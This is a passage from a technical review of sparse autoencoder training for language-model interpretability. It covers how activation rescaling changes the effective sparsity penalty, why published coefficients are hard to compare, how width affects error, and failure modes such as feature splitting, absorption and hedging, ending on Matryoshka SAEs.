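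*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* partly supports this objection. Most dense latents turn out to have a partner that points in the opposite direction and never fires on the same token. An SAE with non-negative activations would need such a pair to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. SAEs trained from different random starting points learn the same dense subspace but divide it into different latents, so the subspace is unlikely to be an accident of a single training run, though the individual latents may be arbitrary. The frequency penalty may therefore remove latents that are hard to interpret without making the underlying dense signal sparser, and automated interpretability scores cannot show whether the rarer latents that replace them match anything in the model.

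## Input scale and the effect of rescaling

λ sets cut-offs in the units of the activations, so the same λ removes more latents in a layer with short residual-stream vectors than in one with long vectors. Most researchers rescale the vectors before training to prevent this. Their rescaling conventions differ in what information they discard, and the meaning of a published λ depends on which one was used.

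### Multiplying every input by a constant

Suppose a researcher multiplies every input vector by $c$. An SAE can reproduce its old behavior at the new scale by multiplying its activations, biases and thresholds by $c$, with the decoder columns still at length one. The error vector becomes $c$ times as long, so the squared error grows by $c^2$, while the sum of the activations grows only by $c$. If $E$ is the old squared error and $S$ the old sum of activations, the new loss is

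$$c^2E + \lambda cS = c^2\left(E + \frac{\lambda}{c}\,S\right).$$

The factor $c^2$ multiplies the whole loss, so it does not change where the minimum is. Training on inputs scaled by $c$ with coefficient $\lambda$ therefore has the same optimum as training on the original inputs with coefficient $\lambda/c$. This ratio is the effective penalty, the strength of the sparsity term relative to the reconstruction error, adjusted for input size.

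An L0 penalty depends on the number of active latents, $N$, which rescaling leaves alone:

$$c^2E + \lambda N = c^2\left(E + \frac{\lambda}{c^2}\,N\right).$$

For an L0 penalty, the effective penalty is $\lambda/c^2$, so it is more sensitive to scale than an L1 penalty. The loss of a TopK SAE has only the term $c^2E$, and K is fixed, so the optimum is the same for every $c$, although a given learning rate may suit one scale better than another.

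The four perpendicular features from the previous section, with strengths 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, show the size of the effect. Here λ is 1.5 for both penalties and K is 2.

| Inputs | Effective λ, L1 | Active, L1 | Effective λ, L0 | Active, L0 | Active, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 3 | 4.5 | 1 | 13.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Unchanged | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Multiplied by 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.17 | 4 | 2 |

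Under the L1 penalty, the squared error is 49% of the vector's squared length for the small inputs, 9% for the unchanged ones and 1% for the large ones. The features and their relative strengths are identical in all three rows. Someone who saw only the active counts might conclude that the large inputs contained four times as many features as the small ones.

With the tanh penalty in Anthropic's 2025 recipe, multiplying the inputs by $c$ divides the effective coefficient by $c^2$. It also makes the tanh $c$ times steeper, because its argument contains the activation. Restoring the old optimum therefore requires changing both the coefficient and the steepness of the tanh.

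The width of the window that JumpReLU training uses to estimate threshold gradients is also relative to the input scale. Lieberum and colleagues set it to 0.001 for inputs with a mean squared norm of 1, and Anthropic sets it to 2 for inputs with a mean norm of $\sqrt{n}$. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, $\sqrt{n}$ is 64, so Anthropic's window would be about 0.031 if the inputs were rescaled to a mean norm of 1, about 31 times as wide as Lieberum and colleagues' window.

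### Why norms grow with depth

In GPT-2 small, residual-stream vectors are longer in deeper layers, and the spread of their norms also changes from layer to layer. Llama 2 and Gemma show similar differences. Lieberum and colleagues found that raw activation norms can vary by several orders of magnitude across the layers and sites of Gemma 2. If the norms at two sites differ by a factor of 100, the same λ is 100 times weaker at the site with larger norms under an L1 penalty and 10,000 times weaker under an L0 penalty.

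Part of the growth follows from the residual stream being a running sum. When a layer adds an output $o$ to the stream $x$, the squared norm becomes

$$\lVert x+o\rVert_2^2 = \lVert x\rVert_2^2 + 2\,x\cdot o + \lVert o\rVert_2^2.$$

Adding an output to the residual stream increases the stream's norm unless the output points far enough against the stream for twice their dot product to outweigh the output's squared norm. In a high-dimensional space, an output unrelated to the stream is nearly perpendicular to it, so the dot product is close to zero. If every output were perpendicular to the stream and equal in size, the norm would grow roughly with the square root of depth.

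Normalisation inside the transformer can make the residual stream's norm grow faster with depth. Gemma 2, for example, applies RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, at the start of every attention and MLP layer. Each layer therefore receives an input of about the same size, however large the stream's norm has become. But an output of fixed size changes the stream's direction less when the stream's norm is larger, so a late layer's output must be larger to have the same relative effect. If every layer added a perpendicular vector 30% as long as the current stream, the norm would grow by 4.4% per layer and by a factor of 5.6 over 40 layers.

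With a fixed λ and no rescaling, growth in the residual stream norm alone is enough to raise L0 with depth, even if later layers represent no more features than earlier ones.

### Rescaling conventions

Researchers have used at least five conventions.

| Convention | What happens to each vector | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Mean norm $\sqrt{n}$ | Division by one constant for the dataset | The overall scale |
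| Mean squared norm 1 | Division by one constant for the dataset | The overall scale |
| Unit norm per token | Subtraction of the average of its own entries, then division by its length | The vector's length, and its component along the direction in which all entries are equal |
| Standardised coordinates | Subtraction of each coordinate's dataset mean, then division by that coordinate's standard deviation | The mean vector, and differences in spread between coordinates |
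| None | Nothing | Nothing |

Anthropic uses the $\sqrt{n}$ convention so that λ has the same meaning across transformers of different sizes. Its later recipe keeps the convention but changes the penalty from L1 to tanh, so the default coefficients of 5 for L1 and 20 for tanh are not comparable. Lieberum and colleagues use a mean squared norm of 1 and aim to make λ and the gradient window transfer more reliably between layers and sites. Dividing all activations by one constant preserves their angles and relative lengths, so it changes only the balance between the loss terms.

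Gao and colleagues normalise each token's vector separately. They subtract the average of that vector's own entries, which can leave most of the dataset's mean vector in place. Putting a reconstruction back into the language model requires restoring the token's original average and length. Per-token normalisation also gives every token the same weight in the error. Without it, a vector ten times as long as another contributes 100 times as much squared error for the same relative error. A TopK SAE is therefore sensitive to a divisor that varies between tokens, even though it is insensitive to a single constant applied to the whole dataset.

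Standardising the coordinates changes the geometry more, because directions that were perpendicular may no longer be. If two coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, the direction (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 10) and points almost entirely along the second coordinate. An error of 0.1 in the second coordinate then adds as much to the reconstruction loss as an error of 10 in the first. An SAE trained this way may find a different dictionary even with the same K.

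Studies in 2026 still differed on whether to rescale activations. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) standardised residual-stream activations from two Gemma models and Llama 3.2 1B, using statistics from 50,000 samples. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) used raw activations from Pythia, Qwen and Llama models. Both studies used TopK, so neither had a λ that depended on input scale, but their SAEs minimised reconstruction error in different geometries.

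A study can also mix conventions. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) trained TopK SAEs on standardised activations but used raw activations in their main experiment, where they swapped the values of shared latents between languages. Their results for Qwen were stable when they checked representative layers with standardised inputs. The mismatch could matter more elsewhere, because if an encoder was trained on inputs with the mean removed, the mean vector in raw inputs adds the same contribution on every token, and a large mean can push the same latents into the top K each time.

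A large mean vector in the inputs would raise the overlap between languages regardless of what the model represents. Bogdanov and Huang report that languages shared 87–96% of active latents in Gemma 3 4B, compared with 4–6% in Llama 3.2 3B. If those figures come from the runs on raw inputs, part of the difference could be due to the size of the mean vectors.

### Putting the constant back into the weights

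A user of a trained SAE would have to divide each new activation by the training constant, encode it, and multiply the reconstruction by the constant again. Lieberum and colleagues avoid this by changing the SAE's parameters after training. Let $C$ be the constant, so that the training input was $x = x_{\mathrm{raw}}/C$. The new parameters are

$$b'_{\mathrm{enc}} = C\,(b_{\mathrm{enc}} - W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,b_{\mathrm{dec}}), \qquad b'_{\mathrm{dec}} = C\,b_{\mathrm{dec}}, \qquad \theta' = C\,\theta.$$

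The encoder and decoder matrices stay the same. The new encoder bias also includes the subtraction of the decoder bias, so the encoder can take the raw vector. Every activation is $C$ times as large as in training, and the same latents fire.

In the toy SAE from the first section, the input was (1.2, 1.6, 1.0) and every encoder bias was −0.2. If $C$ had been 10, the raw vector would be (12, 16, 10) and the adjusted bias would be −2. The two active latents would have activations of 18 and 8, and the reconstruction would be (10.8, 14.4, 8.0), ten times the earlier one. L0 and the fraction of variance unexplained would not change. But the activations would be in the layer's raw units, so an activation of 18 may be strong in an early layer and weak in a late one.

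The same approach works for standardised coordinates, except that the matrices change too. Each encoder weight is divided by the standard deviation of the coordinate it reads, and each decoder weight is multiplied by the standard deviation of the coordinate it writes to, so the decoder columns no longer have length one. The approach doesn't work for per-token normalisation, because the divisor is different for every token.

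Scale still matters when someone applies a trained SAE to a different model. The SAE's thresholds are fixed, so inputs with larger norms activate more latents. When Lieberum and colleagues applied their base-model SAEs to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, they also tried rescaling the tuned model's activations to the base model's average norm. Rescaling lowered L0 for individual SAEs, which suggests that the tuned activations had somewhat larger norms. The trade-off between sparsity and error became very slightly worse, so they found no evidence that rescaling helps.

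### Why published coefficients are hard to compare

Published L1 coefficients differ by a factor of more than 60,000. Anthropic's default is 5. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, a post on SAEs for a one-layer model, uses 0.008, 0.012 and 0.016. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses $8\times10^{-5}$ for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Much of this range may come from how each team scales the inputs and the error.

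Anthropic reports that it sums the squared error over the entries and sets the mean norm to $\sqrt{n}$, so its coefficient of 5 can be fully converted to other conventions. For a stream of 768 dimensions, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 27.7. Rescaling the inputs to a mean norm of 1 multiplies them by $c = 1/27.7$, so the new coefficient must be $5c$, or about 0.18, to keep the effective penalty at 5. If the squared error is also averaged over the 768 entries instead of summed, the coefficient must be divided by a further 768.

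| Inputs | Squared error summed | Squared error averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Norm $\sqrt{768}$ | 5 | 0.0065 |
| Norm 1 | 0.18 | 0.00023 |

All four coefficients give the same optimum up to scale. In each case, the one-latent rule from the previous section sets a feature's activation to zero if its strength is below 9% of the input's norm.

Only half of this conversion is possible for the one-layer model's coefficients. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* averages the squared error over the input dimension, so a coefficient of 0.012 would become 24.6 with summed error if the input had 2,048 entries. The post does not give the norm of the inputs, so the effective penalty is unknown.

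The coefficient in Ge and colleagues' paper is even harder to convert. They normalise the inputs to a norm of $\sqrt{768}$ and also divide the error by a measure of the output's spread. Their printed formula omits the squares, so it is unclear whether the divisor is a length or a squared length. If the squared error is averaged, their $8\times10^{-5}$ would be equivalent to about 47 in Anthropic's convention when divided by the squared length, and about 1.7 when divided by the length. Their penalty could therefore be much stronger or considerably weaker than Anthropic's default.

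The dimension also appears in formulas for shrinkage. Ge and colleagues quote a result by Wright and Sharkey that an L1 coefficient $\lambda$ in $d$ dimensions lowers a feature's activation by $\lambda d/2$. In the previous section, the reduction was $\lambda/2$. Averaging the squared error over the entries instead of summing it would produce the extra factor of $d$.

The effect of an L0 penalty depends on the square of the input norm. Some of the Gemma Scope SAEs use a coefficient of 0.001 with summed error and a mean squared norm of 1. The one-latent cut-off is then the square root of the coefficient, about 0.032, so a latent has to account for roughly 3% of the typical input norm to reduce the error by more than the penalty it adds. Expressing the cut-off as a share of the norm allows only a rough comparison between settings, because real latents overlap and L0 and L1 penalties treat surviving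 activations differently.

### What a shared coefficient does and does not fix

In Anthropic's results, rescaling did not make the same λ produce the same number of active latents across activation types or models. The runs in the previous section all followed the $\sqrt{n}$ convention, but at the same λ, the four-layer model's MLP activations had two to three times as many active latents as its residual stream. With λ = 5, L0 for MLP activations was 39 in a one-layer model and 70 in the four-layer model.

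The scaling convention may account for some of the difference between the MLP activations and the residual stream. If the MLP layer has the usual four neurons per stream dimension, scaling both to norm $\sqrt{n}$ makes the MLP vectors twice as long, so the same λ is half as strong relative to their length. A fairer comparison would be between λ = 10 on the MLP activations and λ = 5 on the residual stream. In the four-layer model, those runs had L0 values of 26 and 33, much closer than at equal λ, and normalised errors of 0.185 and 0.163. Anthropic does not make this comparison, and it depends on the model having the usual ratio of widths. The scaling convention also doesn't explain the difference between the two MLP sites, unless those models differed in width too.

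The choice between a norm of $\sqrt{n}$ and a norm of 1, where $n$ is the dimension, reflects an assumption about how features share the norm. If a vector is the sum of $k$ perpendicular features of equal strength, each has strength $\sqrt{n/k}$ when the norm is $\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{k}$ when it is 1. A norm of $\sqrt{n}$ therefore keeps feature strengths constant across models if the number of active features grows in proportion to $n$, while a norm of 1 does so if that number stays the same. Within one model's residual stream, $n$ is the same at every layer, so the choice doesn't affect comparisons between layers.

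Rescaling vectors to a common norm gives them the same cut-off relative to their length, but their active counts can still differ because the count also depends on how that length is distributed among features. Suppose one vector of length 10 is made of four perpendicular features at strength 5, and another of the same length is made of 100 perpendicular features at strength 1. With an L1 coefficient of 1.5, the cut-off is 0.75 and all the features stay active, so the counts are 4 and 100. With a coefficient of 3, the cut-off is 1.5 and the counts are 4 and 0.

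This dependence is useful for studying layers, because a difference in L0 that remains after rescaling could carry information about the activations. Ge and colleagues used one coefficient for all their residual-stream SAEs on normalised inputs, and L0 still ranged from 7 to 126. Differences in overall norm cannot explain that range, though differences in the make-up of the norm could.

### When a few components take up the norm

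A single constant works well only if the length it measures belongs mostly to the variation that the latents have to explain. Write each activation as $x = \mu + r$, where $\mu$ is the mean vector over the dataset and $r$ is the rest. Because $r$ averages to zero,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x\rVert_2^2 = \lVert\mu\rVert_2^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r\rVert_2^2.$$

Let $p$ be the share of the mean squared norm that comes from the mean activation $\mu$. After rescaling to a mean squared norm of 1, the part that varies around $\mu$ has a root mean square length of $\sqrt{1-p}$. The effective penalty on that part is larger than in a layer with no mean offset, by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-p}$ under L1 and $1/(1-p)$ under L0. If $\mu$ accounts for 90% of the mean squared norm, these factors are 3.2 and 10.

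The four-feature vector has a squared length of 21.25. Adding a perpendicular mean vector with nine times that squared length, then rescaling the sum to the original length, divides every feature strength by 3.2. With λ = 1.5, the L1 penalty then leaves one latent active instead of three. The decoder bias can reproduce the mean without activating any latents, but the rescaling constant was computed with the mean included. Subtracting the mean before computing the constant would avoid the problem.

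Ge and colleagues removed the decoder bias to simplify their circuit analysis. Without this bias, the latents also have to reconstruct the mean activation. Some latents may fire on nearly every token to do this, which would add to L0, so their SAEs' active counts may depend partly on how large the mean is at each layer.

A few very long vectors cause a similar problem. If one token in each sequence of 128 has a norm 30 times that of the others, as might happen with an unusual first token, it accounts for 88% of the total squared norm. Setting the mean squared norm to 1 then leaves each ordinary token with a norm of 0.35. Compared with the same data without the long token, the effective penalty on ordinary tokens is 2.8 times as strong under L1 and 8 times as strong under L0. Setting the mean norm instead, as Anthropic does, reduces these factors to 1.2 and 1.5 because the norms are not squared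 before averaging.

The sparsity penalty is too weak on tokens with long activation vectors, which may let many latents fire on them. These tokens also dominate the reconstruction error. TopK removes the first effect but not the second, because learning directions that reconstruct the longest vectors still reduces the loss most. Normalising each token separately or leaving out the long ones removes the imbalance.

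Lieberum and colleagues exclude beginning-of-sequence, end-of-sequence and padding tokens from both training and evaluation. Mendoza-Smith keeps all 128 positions of every sequence, including any padding, and does not rescale. At layer 5 of Pythia-70M, the last of its six layers, a standard SAE trained this way did worse than replacing the activation with zeros. Mendoza-Smith interprets this as a limitation of that stage of the model. Tokens with extremely large activations are another possible explanation, because the training loss weights each vector by its squared length. A run with normalised or filtered inputs could help distinguish the two explanations.

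Extreme coordinates are harder to handle than a large mean, because they vary between tokens and a fixed bias cannot reproduce them. If one coordinate of a 768-dimensional stream has a standard deviation of 50 and all the others have a standard deviation of 1, the large coordinate carries 77% of the variance. An SAE that reconstructs it perfectly and predicts the mean for the other 767 therefore has an FVU of 0.23. The constant that rescales the norm also depends mostly on that coordinate, so the penalty on everything else is too strong.

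Borobia and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that a few components carry much of the variance in Gemma 3 1B. Google's released SAE for that model had an FVU of 0.011 on the activations of the unpruned model, with an average of 11 active latents. Their SAEs, trained on standardised activations with 64 active latents, had an FVU of 0.367. For Gemma 2 2B, the gap was much smaller: 0.267 for the released SAE, with 89 active latents, and 0.409 for theirs. A low FVU with so few latents is what one would expect if a handful of directions or tokens dominated the raw variance of Gemma 3. The released SAEs also differed from theirs in training data and design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of standardisation.

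In the same study, two planned runs at layer 18 of Gemma 3 failed because activations overflowed the 16-bit number format, whose largest finite value is 65,504, while the runs at layer 12 succeeded. This suggests that very large values occur deeper in the network, but it does not show which tokens or coordinates produced them. Rescaling activations after collection cannot recover values that have overflowed. Lieberum and colleagues used 32-bit precision in all their experiments.

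### An SAE with bounded activations

An early attempt to make sparsity independent of input length, the normalised SAE, changed the activation function as well as the penalty. The motivation came from SAEs trained on several layers at once with a single coefficient: some layers had around ten active latents and others around a hundred. The new design computes

$$f = \tanh\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}} + \epsilon)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f,$$

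where $\epsilon$ is random noise. Every activation lies between 0 and 1, and the decoder columns can have any length. Longer inputs lead to longer columns instead of larger activations.

On its own, this would again allow the model to reduce the penalty by using tiny activations with very long columns. The noise prevents this because the function is steep near zero, so noise changes a small activation by a large fraction of its value, and a long column would magnify that change. Activations near 1 hardly change. Training therefore favors activations close to 0 or 1, so their sum approximates L0.

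The squared error still grows with the square of the input norm, but the sum of bounded activations does not. To compensate, the design multiplies each layer's coefficient by the square of that layer's mean input norm. This has the same effect as rescaling the inputs by a constant under an L0 penalty, because multiplying λ by $c^2$ cancels the division by $c^2$ derived above.

In the published derivation, the error is written as an unsquared length but expanded as a squared one. The argument holds if the error is squared throughout. An unsquared error would grow in proportion to $c$, as the L1 penalty does, so the effective penalty would not depend on scale.

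The experiment covered every layer of GPT-2 small, with two ordinary runs and two normalised ones that used different coefficients and learning rates. In the ordinary runs, layers with longer inputs tended to have a higher L0, although the linear fit was poor. The normalised runs showed no statistically significant positive relation, but L0 still rose and then fell with depth. The reconstructions also had nearly the right length, which suggests that the new design had largely removed shrinkage.

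This is modest evidence that input norm caused part of the difference between layers. A twelve-layer model gives few points for fitting a line, so the test could have missed a real relation. The comparison also changed the activation function, noise, column lengths and penalty scale all at once. An ordinary SAE trained on inputs rescaled by one constant per layer would have been a more informative control.

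Bounding the activations also has drawbacks. The normalised SAEs converged more slowly and had slightly higher reconstruction error. Some of their decoder columns pointed in almost the same direction, which the designer attributed to directions that occur at different strengths. An activation near 1 cannot encode how strong a feature is, so the SAE may need several latents, with decoder columns of different lengths, to represent one feature. Its active count would then partly reflect variation in feature strength.

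In the first comparison of reconstruction quality, L0 could differ by up to a factor of two, and a reader objected that a gap that size makes a large difference. In a second comparison, at layer 5, L0 was almost equal and there was no visible difference in loss recovered. As noted earlier, though, loss recovered is a weak test on the residual stream.

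## Latent width

Researchers choose an SAE's width without knowing how many features the language model represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, distinguishes the number of features, which is a property of the model, from width, which is a training setting. A wider SAE usually reconstructs activations better at the same L0 but tends to split general concepts among many latents.

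### What extra latents cost

For a residual stream of 768 dimensions, an expansion factor of 32 gives 24,576 latents. The encoder and decoder matrices have 18.9 million entries each, and the biases bring the total to 37.8 million parameters. A JumpReLU SAE also has a threshold for each latent, which adds 24,576 parameters.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Here that is about 230 million operations per token. Anthropic's default of 200,000 steps, with 4,096 tokens per step, covers 819 million tokens and takes about $1.9\times10^{17}$ operations. A processor that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second would finish in half an hour. Storing the activations at 32-bit precision would take 2.5 terabytes. Doubling the width doubles the parameters and the arithmetic but leaves the activation storage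 unchanged.

The compute needed for training rises quickly with model size. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 vectors through an SAE with 131,000 latents in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips. At that speed, training one SAE at one layer on their usual 8 billion tokens takes about a day.

One way to widen an SAE with fewer learned decoder values is to give each decoder column only a few non-zero entries. Mendoza-Smith tried this on Qwen2.5-3B with seven learned entries per column, which cut the number of learned decoder values by a factor of 293. The SAE kept 84% of the loss recovered by an ordinary one, though loss recovered is a lenient measure on the residual stream.

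### Lower error at the same L0

An SAE with K active latents approximates each vector with K directions from its dictionary. A larger dictionary offers more combinations, so the best one usually fits more closely. It also lets the choice of active latents convey more information about each token, about 160 bits more when K = 32 and the width grows from $2^{15}$ to $2^{20}$ latents. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it unfair to compare widths by reconstruction error alone.

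They nevertheless found that error falls with width in a regular way. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the network, until the error had nearly stopped falling. For width $m$, they fitted the normalised error with

$$L(m,K)=e^{\alpha+\beta_K\ln K+\beta_m\ln m+\gamma\ln K\ln m}+e^{\zeta+\eta\ln K},$$

where $\alpha=-0.50$, $\beta_K=0.26$, $\beta_m=-0.017$, $\gamma=-0.042$, $\zeta=-1.32$ and $\eta=-0.085$. At a fixed K, the first term is a power of the width with exponent $-(0.017+0.042\ln K)$. The second is a floor that extra latents cannot lower. The formula gives these errors:

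| Latents | K = 32 | K = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{15}$ (33,000) | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| $2^{20}$ (1 million) | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| $2^{24}$ (17 million) | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Floor | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The error above the floor follows a power law in width, with an exponent of −0.16 for K = 32 and −0.22 for K = 128, so doubling the width removes 11% and 14% of that error, respectively. At $2^{15}$ latents, quadrupling K reduces the error almost as much as multiplying the width by 32. The power law holds only while K is far below the input dimension, because reconstruction becomes trivial as K approaches it. At the same K, larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error.

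Even very wide SAEs lose a lot of information that the language model uses. When Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, its prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

#### Width or more training

Wider SAEs also need more data. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $m^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $m^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. Doubling the width therefore takes 50–60% more tokens and about three times the compute. Each latent still fires on over 20% fewer tokens on average, so Gao and colleagues expect this trend to break eventually.

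Training compute grows with the product of width and steps, so with a fixed budget, more latents mean fewer training steps. In April 2024, Anthropic varied both for L1 SAEs trained on the residual stream of a four-layer model and looked for the lowest loss at each compute budget. The team expected the qualitative trends to apply broadly but the details to depend on the model, the layer and the optimiser. The split between width and steps can affect L0 more than it affects the loss. The 30% drop in L0 described earlier came from halving the width and doubling the training time, at about the same total compute.

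#### What later work revises

Both scaling studies fitted their trends at a single depth in each model. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) found that reconstruction error differs sharply between layers in ways that single-layer laws do not explain. They kept the width exponent but fitted a separate one for each layer. In both models they studied, the geometry of the activations predicted these exponents, but depth alone did not do so reliably.

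The activations lie near a manifold, a smooth surface that may be curved. In 150 synthetic manifolds, the number of dimensions controlled how quickly error fell with width, and curvature controlled how much error remained at the largest width. At the six Gemma layers with enough widths to estimate an error floor, the floors followed the same geometric ordering. Gao and colleagues had suggested unstructured noise as one source of the floor, and curvature is another possible source.

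A wider SAE can have lower reconstruction error without representing more concepts. For example, suppose the language model represents one quantity as an angle, with activations spread evenly around a circle, and the SAE can use only one latent per token. With four evenly spaced latents, the average squared error is 18% of the activations' squared length. It falls to 5% with eight latents and 1.3% with sixteen, although all the latents describe the same quantity.

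Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied this effect with a mathematical model of how an SAE allocates its latents. In one regime, the SAE uses so many latents to represent manifolds that it learns far fewer features than it has latents. Their evidence on whether real SAEs are in that regime is preliminary. If they are, smooth scaling curves would be weak evidence of how many features a wide SAE has found.

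### The Gemma Scope width ladder

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 2, after layer 12 in the 2B model and layer 20 in the 9B model. The widths doubled from $2^{14}$ to $2^{19}$ latents, with matching values of λ. At layer 20, wider SAEs had lower delta LM loss at the same L0. The narrowest SAEs trained on 4 billion tokens and the others on 8 billion, so the difference between the $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ SAEs also includes an effect of training length.

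Most latents fired less often as width increased, although a cluster of very frequent ones remained. Part of the decline is arithmetic, because the average L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies. At an L0 of 50, the mean frequency is 0.31% with $2^{14}$ latents and 0.0095% with $2^{19}$. This 32-fold drop would occur whether the additional latents represented new concepts or fragments of old ones.

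With λ at $6\times10^{-4}$, L0 was about 50 at every width in this ladder. This fits the one-latent rule for an L0 penalty, whose cut-off of $\sqrt{\lambda}$ does not depend on width. An extra latent can still raise L0 by representing a previously missed feature, or lower it by replacing two other latents. These effects may have roughly cancelled out at layer 20. The result covers one layer and one type of penalty, so an L1 SAE may behave differently.

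McDougall and colleagues report that wider SAEs also had better fidelity on the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B, but width did not significantly affect automated interpretability scores.

There are exceptions at other sites. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Qwen3-1.7B. On attention outputs, the wider SAEs preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers at the same L0. They suggest that the wider dictionary splits stable features into less consistent pieces, but they did not test this, and optimisation difficulties could have a similar effect.

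### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, a concept that has one latent in a narrow SAE has several in a wider one. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into latents for base64 digits, base64 letters and base64-encoded ASCII text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites feature splitting as a puzzle for anyone who takes SAE latents to be the vectors the model itself uses, since the set of latents changes with width.

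*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured splitting in Gemma Scope SAEs by training a classifier for each letter to identify tokens that start with it, a task with known answers. Each classifier could use only k latents. If one latent captures "starts with L", adding a second should help little. For L, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose sharply between k = 1 and k = 2, so at least two latents shared the concept. For N, the score barely changed. Across SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents, splitting was more common at lower L0.

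Splitting is less harmful if the resulting latents correspond to real distinctions and a reader can tell that they belong together. A model may well distinguish digits from letters in base64, which are different things. The general concept is harder to recover when it is split into hundreds of latents and no single latent covers all of it.

### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a general latent does not fire on some examples of its feature because a more specific latent fires instead. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example from the residual stream of a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female names and on words such as "she", "her" and "girl". An SAE with 1,000 latents had an almost identical latent, but it often did not fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which had latents of their own.

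This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the model represents "female" and "Lily" as perpendicular directions with strength 1. An ordinary female word is then (1, 0), and "Lily", which is also female, is (1, 1). If the latents point along the two axes, both fire on "Lily". If the Lily latent points along (1, 1) instead, it can reconstruct the word alone, with an activation of 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way, but L0 on "Lily" falls from 2 to 1 and the L1 norm falls from 2 to 1.41.

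The decoder direction of the Lily latent still contains the information about gender, but a reader who looks only at which latents fire cannot see it. *A is for Absorption* found higher absorption rates in wider and sparser SAEs. Absorption also complicates comparisons of reconstruction error at matched L0, because it lowers L0 without raising the error. An SAE that avoids absorption therefore tends to look worse in these comparisons.

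Absorption can also be partial. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), which uses images, describes a "soft" form in which the general and specific latents both fire, but the general one tends to be weaker when the specific one is stronger. A test that checks only whether the general latent is active would miss this.

### Composed latents

A composed latent represents a combination of features that can also occur separately, such as "French text" and "legal text". An SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by adding a latent for French legal text, even if the language model has no such combined feature. The features in a composed latent may be unrelated, whereas in absorption the specific feature always implies the general one.

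Wide SAEs have more spare latents for combinations of features they already represent. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of tokens, independently, and both already have a latent. Adding a latent for the combination would save one active latent on 1% of tokens, which lowers an L0-penalised loss by $0.01\lambda$. Adding a latent for a missing feature C, present on 0.5% of tokens with strength 1, would lower the loss by $0.005(1-\lambda)$. The latent for the combination therefore lowers the loss more whenever λ exceeds 1/3. Lieberum and colleagues consider it plausible that wide SAEs use latents for frequent combinations instead of new features.

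*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tested whether an SAE's latents are made of simpler parts by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. Latents from large SAEs often broke down into combinations of latents from a smaller SAE, so increasing width does not necessarily bring latents closer to indivisible units. The smaller SAE's latents may also be mixtures, so they need not be the model's own units either.

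### Feature hedging

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features merges parts of correlated features into one latent, both in toy models and in SAEs trained on language models. This hedging was more severe in narrower SAEs, and it is the only one of these four failures that extra latents ease.

Reconstruction error causes this, as the Lily example shows. Suppose there is only one latent, with no bias and no sparsity penalty. If it points along the "female" axis, it reconstructs ordinary female words perfectly but misses the Lily component, for an average squared error of 0.5. The best direction is about (0.85, 0.53), which lowers the average error to 0.19. A latent with this direction adds some of the Lily component to the reconstruction whenever it fires, including on other female words.

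A second latent removes the need for this compromise, but the sparsity penalty can then cause absorption. Chanin and colleagues argue that both conditions for hedging, too few latents and correlated features, almost certainly hold in real language models. They suspect hedging is one of the main reasons SAEs do worse than supervised methods.

### Matryoshka training

Matryoshka SAEs, named after nested Russian dolls, try to keep general concepts intact in a wide dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes them as several nested autoencoders trained at once. With 24,576 latents, for example, the nested dictionaries might contain the first 1,536, the first 6,144 and all 24,576. Each training step then works as follows:

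1. The encoder computes the latent activations for a batch of tokens.
2. The decoder reconstructs each token from the first 1,536 latents alone, then from the first 6,144, then from all of them.
3. The loss adds up the errors of the three reconstructions, together with any sparsity penalty.
4. The optimiser updates the weights to reduce this total.

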